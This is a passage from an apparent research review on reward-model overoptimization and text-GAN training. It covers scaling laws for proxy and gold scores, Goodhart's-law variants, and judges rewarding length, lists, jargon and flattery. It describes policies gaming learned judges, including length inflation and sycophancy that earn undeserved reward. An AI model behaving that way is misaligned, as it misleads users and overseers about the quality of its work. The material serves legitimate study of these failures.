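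Even exact scores can reduce variety, so a collapse does not show that the generator exploited an error. Retraining the discriminator should in principle reverse the collapse. If people write a certain sentence once in a million times and the generator writes it half the time, an ideal discriminator would assign odds of 2 in a million that a given copy was written by a person. So if a generator stays collapsed, either the discriminator has not adapted to its output or the generator cannot recover. It is plausible that the generator cannot recover, because a generator that produces only one sentence gets no information about any other.

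The question of whether collapse counts as overoptimization came up in the comments on Barak and Edelman's post *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. Barak had called the risk that jointly trained networks settle into a bad equilibrium "well understood", and later explained that he meant people knew it was a problem, not that they could solve it. The writer Gwern Branwen objected to calling mode collapse in GANs either understood or unsolved. He asked for evidence that it persists in very large image generators such as BigGAN, and for evidence against one proposed explanation, that training batches vary too little.

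Barak made the broader claim in reply that whenever one model learns to rate outputs while another learns to produce outputs it rates highly, the two can drift together away from good outputs. He gave the example of overoptimization in the training of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model.

One of the 2022 scaling paper's three authors replied that its reward models had learned only from the original policy's samples, whereas GAN discriminators constantly receive new data, which should reduce overoptimization. The author added that "GAN mode collapse is largely unrelated to this effect of overoptimization" and that Gwern's point had mostly been about mode collapse.

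This remark was made in a discussion, and no experiment supports it. It does not contradict the scaling paper's opening, which refers only to "static" discriminators, but it narrows what that paper can support. If the reply is right, a collapsed GAN is not an example of overoptimization, and evidence for premise 2 has to come from the discriminator's errors.

### High scores for the wrong text

The best evidence of such errors comes from an experiment on news summaries by Scialom and colleagues. They sampled one generator, trained by maximum likelihood, at three temperatures: close to 0, where it nearly always picks the most probable word; 1, the usual setting; and infinity, where every word is equally probable. They then trained a separate discriminator on each set of samples and a fourth on all three sets together. The table gives the average probability each discriminator assigned to a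 text being human-written.

| Generated text used to train the discriminator | Human summaries | Samples at T = 0 | Samples at T = 1 | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| T = 1 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Random words | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

SeqGAN-style training sampled at T = 1, so it used the discriminator in the second row. That discriminator scored the T = 0 summaries at 0.76, almost as high as human ones. Yet those summaries were distinguishable from human text, since the discriminator in the first row, trained on such samples, scored them at 0.17. A generator trained against the second discriminator could therefore raise its average score from 0.23 to 0.76 by becoming more predictable, without learning anything new about how people write.

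This experiment is good evidence of an error that a generator could exploit, but not of a generator exploiting it. Scialom and colleagues trained the generator only on human summaries, so it had never received a discriminator's score. The text was also not obviously bad. Summarization systems normally produce something close to their most probable output because it tends to be better than a random sample. When a discriminator gives such a summary a high score, it has mistaken the summary for human writing, but the score may still be a fair judgment of quality.

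Caccia and colleagues observed the drop in entropy we would expect if generators took this route. But they did not report the discriminator's scores alongside it, and ordinary score maximization would cause the same drop.

Sentence length is another partial case. In early versions of ScratchGAN, the generator avoided both very short and very long sentences. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had expected the discriminator to notice this easily and push the generator back toward human lengths, but it did so only after they gave it an explicit signal for each word's position. The lengths then matched human text much better, with a slight remaining bias toward short sentences. Their plots of sentence lengths show the mismatch, but not that sentences of the favored lengths earned higher scores than they deserved, so the discriminator may just have given the generator too little information about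 length.

Poor or repetitive text has clearly earned top scores in some cases, but those scores came from the researchers' own metrics. One case is the model that repeated one sequence and scored 4.58. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues produced another with a simple model that chooses each word from statistics about the preceding four. It scored 20.67 on BLEU, against 20.73 for real news text, though its sentences were largely nonsense. Neither model had been trained to raise its score on the metric used.

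If a GAN's generator were exploiting the discriminator during training, the discriminator's score would rise while the quality of the text fell. Scialom and colleagues recorded the discriminator's scores while training several GANs on summaries. In the ordinary GAN, which sampled at T = 1, score and quality both fell, as dominance predicts. The discriminator recognized generated text more easily as training went on, and the summaries' ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, was 38.98, compared with 42.34 for the maximum likelihood model. The discriminator was also changing during training, so its scores at different times are not strictly comparable, and the recordings could have missed brief exploitation between its updates.

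Such brief exploitation was possible because Scialom and colleagues updated the discriminator only at the end of each epoch, a full pass through the training data, so the generator trained against a fixed discriminator until then. Measuring how much the generator gained from this delay would require scoring its newest text with both the old discriminator and the updated one. Scialom and colleagues ran the reverse test, using the latest discriminator to score text from an earlier generator, which is relevant to cycling.

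### Cycling and the ColdGAN remedy

The table also shows how a cycle could start. A discriminator trained on T = 1 samples gives high scores to predictable text, so the generator becomes more predictable. Retraining the discriminator on that output would produce something like the one in the first row, which scores predictable text at 0.17 and T = 1 text at 0.84. The generator would then score higher by becoming more random again. The two networks could keep adapting to each other indefinitely without the writing improving.

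Scialom and colleagues observed mild forgetting, but nobody observed a full cycle of this kind in the text experiments. Their discriminator scored the current generator's T = 1 samples at 0.23 on average and samples from one epoch earlier at 0.31, so it was slightly worse at recognizing older machine text. They connected this to oscillations that other researchers had seen in GANs.

As a precaution against cycling, they replaced 1% of the discriminator's training examples with text that the generator had written earlier. Without this precaution, the BLEU score fell only slightly, from 16.86 to 16.72 on summaries and from 20.55 to 20.52 on question writing. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues likewise found no improvement from training against past versions of the networks. Cycling does not seem to have held back either system much, though it was a plausible danger.

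The main change in ColdGANs was to sample at a low temperature during training. Scialom and colleagues still updated the generator at its normal temperature, because the network could have cancelled out a lower one by rescaling its outputs. They corrected for the difference with importance weights. If a sentence is four times as probable under cold sampling as under the generator itself, its reward counts for a quarter as much. This keeps the average update the same as with ordinary sampling. In the best version, most samples came from nucleus sampling, which leaves out the least probable words at each step, and the rest from sampling at T = 0.2.

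The discriminator trained on the same low-temperature samples, so it became accurate on the predictable text that an ordinary discriminator mistook for human writing. The reward was 1 if the discriminator classified a text as human and 0 otherwise. Earlier researchers had worked hard to provide more detailed rewards.

ColdGANs outperformed maximum likelihood at every level of variety on news text, which Scialom and colleagues believed no earlier GAN had done. With a generator of 60 million parameters, the best version made modest gains, raising ROUGE-1 on summaries from 42.34 to 42.54 and BLEU on questions from 19.65 to 20.55. The ordinary GAN fell below maximum likelihood on both tasks. With a larger pretrained model, the gain was also modest, with BLEU on questions rising from 22.68 to 23.05.

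Three professional English speakers then rated questions on a scale from 1 to 5. For fluency, human questions averaged 3.66, maximum likelihood questions 3.80, and ColdGAN questions 4.36. For whether the text answered the question, human questions scored highest at 4.22, followed by maximum likelihood at 4.11 and the ColdGAN at 4.01, although the differences from the human questions were not statistically significant. The ColdGAN was trained to pass as human, but its questions were rated well above human ones for fluency. Scialom and colleagues suggest this is because people write more informally and make more grammatical mistakes.

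The success of cold sampling might mean that the error at low temperatures had been misleading ordinary GANs. But cold sampling also makes the generator's updates less noisy, because it avoids the strange words that ordinary sampling occasionally picks. Scialom and colleagues changed both things at once, so their results cannot separate the two explanations.

### Which failure was most common

Mode collapse was the most commonly reported symptom, and both Caccia and colleagues and de Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe it as a general problem of earlier text GANs. Among the causes, researchers paid most attention to the lack of a usable reward. According to Scialom and colleagues, most earlier work tried to solve this by giving the generator more detailed feedback, for example by ranking sentences against one another or scoring every word. Pretraining served the same purpose by giving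 the generator a starting point that the discriminator would not reject outright. These efforts suggest that the main obstacles were the discriminator's dominance over the generator and noise in the policy gradient.

None of these three papers reports a generator whose discriminator score rose while its text got worse, so Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. Text discriminators had errors that a generator could have exploited, and generators did lose variety in a way that would have exploited one of those errors. But no one showed that the discriminators' scores caused this loss of variety.

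Text discriminators may have been easy to exploit, despite the lack of evidence that generators did so. Noisy gradients, small learning rates and short adversarial training gave these generators little chance to find the discriminator's errors, and researchers rarely recorded both the discriminator's score and an independent measure of quality during the same run. The student that Chi and colleagues trained against a frozen discriminator drifted into very long responses. This is a more likely example of exploitation than anything in the earlier GANs, and it involved a much stronger model and optimizer.

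## Overoptimization of reward models, as measured

In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested whether training a policy against a reward model raises the score while lowering quality. They recorded a gold score for true quality alongside the reward model's proxy score.

### A reward model in place of people

Human ratings are the obvious gold score, but measuring a whole curve takes more of them than most laboratories can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model play the part of the people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment then ran as follows:

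1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of responses to a broad range of instructions.
2. The gold model labeled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation.
3. They trained proxy reward models on the rest, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
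4. They optimized the policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling with n up to 60,000 or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold gain of 1 therefore means an improvement of one standard deviation.

One prompt in their paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a lower gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

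The gold model thus preferred the pothole to the sponge, so it makes mistakes too. These don't invalidate the comparison, because the proxy learned only from the gold model's labels. But the curves measure how far one network diverges from another, and a network's divergence from human preferences could behave differently. Gao and colleagues list this among their limitations, noting that reward models may have many errors in common.

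### The two laws

Single prompts are as erratic as the riddle, but averages over many prompts are smooth. The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues describe the gold score with two formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

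R is the gain in gold score. The coefficient α controls how fast quality improves at first, and β controls how strongly the improvement fades and reverses. This β is fitted to the measurements and is unrelated to the penalty weight β_KL. Each method and each judge has its own α and β.

Suppose a best-of-n curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25. Its slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/2β = 2, where the gain peaks at α²/4β = 1.

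| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Drawing four samples brings almost two thirds of the possible gain. The peak is flat, so a developer who draws 1,000 samples instead of 147 wastes computation but loses only 5% of the gain. The last row, at 24 million samples per prompt, is extrapolated beyond the experiment. At the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried, a policy with these coefficients would still be well above its starting quality.

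Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. The formula still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This successful prediction is better evidence for the law than a good fit, which would not be strong evidence because a hump-shaped curve with two adjustable coefficients can fit many data sets.

The reinforcement learning law has weaker support. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues don't expect it to hold near the start. They kept it because the alternatives did worse. For example, replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the initial slope finite, but the law then extrapolates much worse.

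The gain also falls at different rates under the two laws. Under the best-of-n law, it always disappears at twice the distance of the peak, which is four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning law, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and disappears at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5 in the reinforcement learning law, quality would peak at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36 and return to its starting level at about 55 nats.

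Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score then peaks higher. None of the formulas Gao and colleagues tried fitted the proxy score well, although it grew roughly in proportion to d when d was large.

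### Judge size, data and policy size

Larger reward models allowed larger gains. In the best-of-n experiments, α and β changed smoothly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count, and β fell as the model grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every reward model and vary only β. A lower β raises the peak gain and moves it to a larger KL divergence. In the worked example, halving β to 0.125 doubles the peak gain to 2 and moves it from 4 nats to 16.

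More training data for the judge also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, judges of every size did little better than chance. Above it, every judge improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. New comparisons helped much more than repeated passes over the same ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, compared with 0.693 for a judge that always predicts an even split. Four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655. The coefficients followed no simple formula in the amount of data, a problem researchers returned to in 2026.

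Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that what matters is a reward model's accuracy among the best responses, which suggests why a single overall measure such as validation loss might mislead. Best-of-1,000 sampling returns only responses from about the top 0.1% by proxy score, and a reward model that ranks ordinary pairs well may still rank those badly.

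The policy's size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not seem to exploit the judge more. The result was similar with a 3-billion-parameter judge. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, though, and say they could have missed a trend.

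### Four ways for a measure to fail

The measurements show that quality fell but not why. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the possible causes in more detail than Gao and colleagues do. It treats the regressional form of Goodhart's law as unavoidable with any inexact metric, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score.

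The extremal form, in which selection reaches unfamiliar options, comes in two kinds. In one, the metric is a simplification that fits ordinary cases but omits terms that become large in extreme ones. In the other, the relationship between the metric and the goal changes, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument measuring it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal failures are harder to anticipate because the change in behavior is sharp.

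In the causal form of Goodhart's law, someone acts on the metric instead of the goal. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades raises the metric without teaching them anything. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, selection alone can worsen the regressional and extremal forms but cannot produce the causal one. Best-of-n sampling only selects among responses from the starting policy, and the gold score fell under it too, so the fall does not depend on causal Goodhart in this strict sense. Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any feature that correlates with quality without causing it, and they expected such features to behave much like noise.

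The adversarial form involves a second agent with its own goals. In one variety, which Manheim and Garrabrant call the "cobra effect", someone rewards an agent on the metric and the agent's response breaks the link between metric and goal. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, in which British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Reinforcement learning against a judge fits the definition fairly well, even if the policy has no intentions. The adversarial category is therefore wider than the active manipulation that Gao and colleagues had in mind.

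### Why independent noise is not enough

In the regressional form, weakening a KL penalty doesn't lower the optimal policy's average quality if the score is quality plus an error that is independent of quality in the starting policy's responses. The optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β_KL), which equals exp(quality/β_KL) × exp(error/β_KL). Because the error is independent of quality, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of quality. Average quality is therefore the same as with a perfect judge at the same β_KL, and it keeps rising as the penalty weakens. The error only increases the KL divergence needed to reach that quality.

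Best-of-n sampling is more sensitive to noise, and the effect depends on how the noise is distributed. With normal noise, quality still rises steadily. Suppose instead that quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that one response in 1,000 gets a 10-point bonus unrelated to its quality. The average quality of the winner is then about 1.5 at n = 10 and 2.3 at n = 100. At n = 1,000 it drops to 1.4, because most batches now contain a response with the bonus, and that response wins regardless of its quality. At n = 3,000 the average is about 0.9. By n = 10,000 it is back to 1.5, because a batch contains about ten such responses and the best of them wins.

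So independent noise can produce a falling curve if large errors are common enough, but it cannot push average quality below where it started, because a better response always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. The example also shows that the curve need not be a hump. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that Khalaf and colleagues identified conditions under which quality improves steadily, rises and then falls, declines immediately, or declines and then recovers.

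In general, the effect of further optimization depends on the noise's tail, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper measures the correlation between metric and goal among the top-scoring options only. With normal noise, this correlation shrinks toward zero extremely slowly. If the noise is exponential and the goal has an upper limit, the goal levels off. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative and further selection makes things worse.

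Noise of that last kind severely limits selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a metric with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal is safe only for choosing the top 14% of options. Choosing the top 1%, roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, looked for heavy-tailed errors by examining the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but one had an outlier that could indicate a heavier tail. These are scores rather than errors, but heavy-tailed errors would normally make the scores heavy-tailed too.

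Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening a KL penalty raises quality without limit. Gao and colleagues, however, saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality, perhaps because the features that earn undeserved reward also make responses worse. They concede that the explanation could instead be that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones do not.

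Dependence between the judge's errors and response quality can limit the gains from optimization even when the judge is right on average at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the judge scores very good and very bad responses exactly and makes large errors only on responses within one standard deviation of the average. Selecting for extreme scores therefore returns almost only these middling responses, so average quality cannot end up more than one standard deviation above the starting point.

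For quality to fall as the KL penalty weakens, the dependence must be stronger. The rate of change in average quality equals the covariance of quality and score. Since the score is quality plus error, this covariance equals the variance of quality plus the covariance of quality and error. It is negative only if the judge overrates worse responses by enough to outweigh the real differences in quality among the responses the policy currently writes. Extremal Goodhart fits that condition well. Early in training, the policy writes text similar to the judge's training data, and the errors are small. Later it writes unfamiliar text, and the responses that gain the most probability are those the judge overrates most.

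### Which forms count as exploitation

Regressional Goodhart does not fit the word "exploitation", which suggests that the policy raises its score without improving. In the regressional case the policy does improve, but by less than the score indicates, as it would with any imperfect judge. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects, among other things, that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that a definition wide enough to include it covers almost anything.

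The extremal form does fit. The policy's score rises because it writes text that the judge overrates, even as the text gets worse. This can happen without the policy modeling the judge or intending to fool it, just as a generator can exploit a discriminator without a model of it.

Causal Goodhart does not always do much harm. A policy that adds harmless padding to a good answer earns undeserved reward, but the reader loses little. If the padding buries the answer, the response scores higher despite being worse. The adversarial form counts as exploitation under any definition, but it is hard to identify. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* notes that the adversarial category is very broad and refers to agents, while the regressional and extremal forms have statistical definitions.

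A practical test is whether the gold score falls as the proxy score rises. This is stricter than measuring the gap between the two scores, as Gao and colleagues suggest, because ordinary noise also widens the gap by making the proxy overestimate a gold score that is still improving. Their formulas can separate this noise from exploitation. They attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, and most of the β term to extremal Goodhart. On that reading, β measures exploitation, and its decline in larger reward models means that they are harder to exploit.

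### The same curve in other kinds of training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimization still occurs with DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β_KL for each method. In place of a gold score, they used each model's win rate against the summaries in the dataset, as judged by GPT-4.

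For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Under weak KL constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. That is too early for the usual kind of overfitting, since the models had seen no example more than once.

The reinforcement learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. The 2024 data therefore support the finding that win rate rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't show which formula is right.

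Model size had a clear effect here. The 1-billion-parameter models began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this result next to Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly mattered. The two results are compatible because direct alignment uses the policy's own probabilities as the reward model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger reward model, and larger reward models also did better in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

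Overoptimization in direct alignment, which uses a fixed set of responses, may have a different cause from that in ordinary training, where the policy keeps generating new text that the reward model can misrate. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the preference data do not constrain the policy enough. Suppose there are three possible responses, which the starting model writes equally often, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring the first response to the second and one the reverse. The loss is lowest when those two are equally probable. A policy that writes each of them half the time meets this condition, but so does one that writes each 1% of the time and the third, unrated response 98% of the time. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

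The trained models' accuracy at ranking preference pairs was also a poor predictor of how well they wrote. The two were almost unrelated with DPO and SLiC, and only weakly related with IPO, where the relationship disappeared among models of the same size. This agrees with the argument in *Chasing the Tail* that accuracy on typical pairs is the wrong thing to measure. Training on fixed data may be especially risky. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier work in which offline methods degraded more than methods that sample from the current policy, and suggests that a KL constraint computed only on old data restrains the policy poorly.

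Direct alignment only partly supports premise 3, because it has no separate proxy score that keeps rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports both proxy and gold scores in a setting closer to current practice, where the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. In one experiment, it trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on a different set of questions. The proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when gold peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy had reached 72%, while gold had fallen by about three points. On science questions, gold fell 22 points from its peak.

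Premise 3 therefore holds. The pattern appears with both learned reward models and rubrics, and it follows a predictable curve. The main reservation is that the gold score in these experiments is usually another model's judgment, which may share some of the proxy's errors or have its own.

### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues left open how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose an answer. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows like

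√min(log M, K)

While K is below roughly log M, the gain grows with √K, which is d, as in the early part of the 2022 curves. Above that, a larger KL budget no longer helps.

The theory treats the problem as choosing from a pool. Every possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p. The policy knows the outcomes of M comparisons, made without knowledge of the prompt, and has to pick a relevant response. Aouad and colleagues prove that its average gain over a policy with no information about rewards is at most

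σ √(2 min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, the first of which uses the KL budget. A policy that stays close to one with no information can't favor high rewards very strongly. For any t > 0, a standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The limit from the data comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The data contain no information about other responses, so picking one of those yields only the average reward. About 2pM of the compared responses are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy can do no better than pick the best of them. The expected maximum of N normal draws exceeds their mean by at most σ√(2 log N), which grows very slowly with N. Adding 1 to allow for prompts with no relevant response gives the second limit.

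Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can come close to this ceiling. They take √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which uses about M comparisons and gives the complete ranking. Choosing the best relevant response then gives a gain of about σ√(2 log(p√(2M))) when the KL budget is large enough. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, the ceiling is about √2 times this gain when M is large. The same rates hold when the labels are noisy.

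The useful KL budget grows with log M, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 6.9 to 13.8 nats, but the achievable gain rises by a factor of only √2, or 41%. The rule is easier to follow in best-of-n sampling, where KL divergence is close to log n − 1. There n should grow in proportion to M, so a developer with twice as many comparisons can draw twice as many samples. The rule doesn't give the starting value, because nobody knows p for a real set of prompts.

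To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, varying M from 600 to 300,000. For each trained proxy, they drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold gain at any n. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

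A linear fit in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, so the results for the smallest proxies do not distinguish that form from the predicted one. The larger proxies favored √(log M) when labels were noiseless. Under either form, returns to data diminish very quickly. This conclusion also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when the researchers replaced best-of-n with the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

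Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about the effect of more data. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The gains may come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues also never trained a policy, so their test doesn't measure any added effect of reinforcement learning.

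The theory explains why gains stop but not why quality falls. The judge in the proof gives each response its expected true reward given the comparisons, so a response that no one has compared gets the average score. The policy's expected gold score then equals its expected proxy score, so more optimization can bring quality to a plateau but cannot lower it. A shortage of data is therefore not enough to cause overoptimization; the judge must also score some unfamiliar responses higher than its data justify.

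## Length bias, style bias and adversarial inputs

Optimization lowers quality only if the judge overrates some responses. Premise 4 is that reward models and discriminators overrate the same kinds of text.

Researchers have found two kinds of error in reward models. The first is rewarding shortcut features, which are properties a reader can notice, such as length, that correlated with quality in the training data. The model rewards these features regardless of whether the text is good. The second is giving high scores to adversarial inputs, which are texts found by search that a reader would immediately recognize as bad.

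Asking whether a reader would also be misled, and whether a separately trained judge would make the same mistake, helps to tell these errors apart. The answers also affect the remedy, because neither human raters nor a second judge can catch a mistake that they share with the first judge.

### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal et al. (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on three tasks: general questions (WebGPT), with preference labels from people; technical questions (Stack), with labels from upvotes; and conversation (RLCD), with labels from an automatic procedure.

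One study grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared reward model scores before and after training within each group. Suppose training lengthens answers from 100 tokens to 200 and raises the average score from 0 to 1. If the model's 200-token answers averaged 0.9 before training, only 0.1 of the gain came from something other than length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
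| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% is a rough estimate, because few of the trained model's WebGPT answers were short enough to fall in the same length group as the starting model's. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more, and the figure was 15%. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit, so they had less room to grow.

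Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula. An answer of ℓ tokens scored 1 − |ℓ/L − 1|, where L was a target length. With the WebGPT target of 156 tokens, any 78-token answer scored 0.5, regardless of its content. Policies trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as policies trained on the learned reward.

The win rates came from language models that simulated human preferences, and such evaluators may also favor length, but that bias cannot explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the win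 rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

The preference data favored longer answers only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the labels 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each reward model's confidence on its training pairs. Confidence stayed near zero on most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. Where it was confident, it usually favored the longer answer, even when that was the wrong choice. A small number of easy pairs may therefore have strongly influenced the reward model.

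If models rely on length because it is easy to learn, weaker models should rely on it more. In Rafailov and colleagues' direct alignment experiments, length did explain more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones.

### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Longer responses often differ in other features too, so a correlation between length and score does not by itself show which feature the judge is rewarding. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had been rewritten. Four open reward models and three commercial language models judged the pairs. For each feature, three people also judged each of 100 pairs.

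The study reports how often a judge chose the version with more of the feature and how often it disagreed with the majority of people. Both figures are necessary because a reward model and a group of people might each choose the flattering version half the time, but in different pairs.

The judges' strongest preference was for lists, which they chose in 89.5% of pairs. People liked lists nearly as much, and the reward models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15% of pairs. Reward models often preferred jargon or a string of vague, broad claims where people did not, and their choices differed from the majority's on more than half of these pairs. People chose flattering responses about 50% of the time, and the reward models did so about as often, but the commercial evaluators chose them 75% to 85% of the time.

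The training data again contained a weaker version of some of these preferences. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues also cite earlier work in which alignment training easily amplified similar preferences for emojis and other stylistic markers.

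Biases toward different shortcut features can also offset each other. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A judge's preference for longer responses might therefore discourage this kind of flattery, so correcting for length might encourage it.

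### What length corrections achieve

Length inflation still occurs. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning against a reward model doubled the average length of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343.

Early corrections for length bias worked unevenly. Singhal and colleagues tried strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling rewards, penalizing length and excluding long answers from training. These changes often shortened answers considerably, but the answers generally stayed longer than the starting model's, and every change lowered the reward. On two of the three tasks, training with the length penalty did not raise the reward at all.

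They also balanced the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where answers shrank to 148 tokens and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data was right on only 52.6% of pairs, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated with length at 0.62, down from 0.67.

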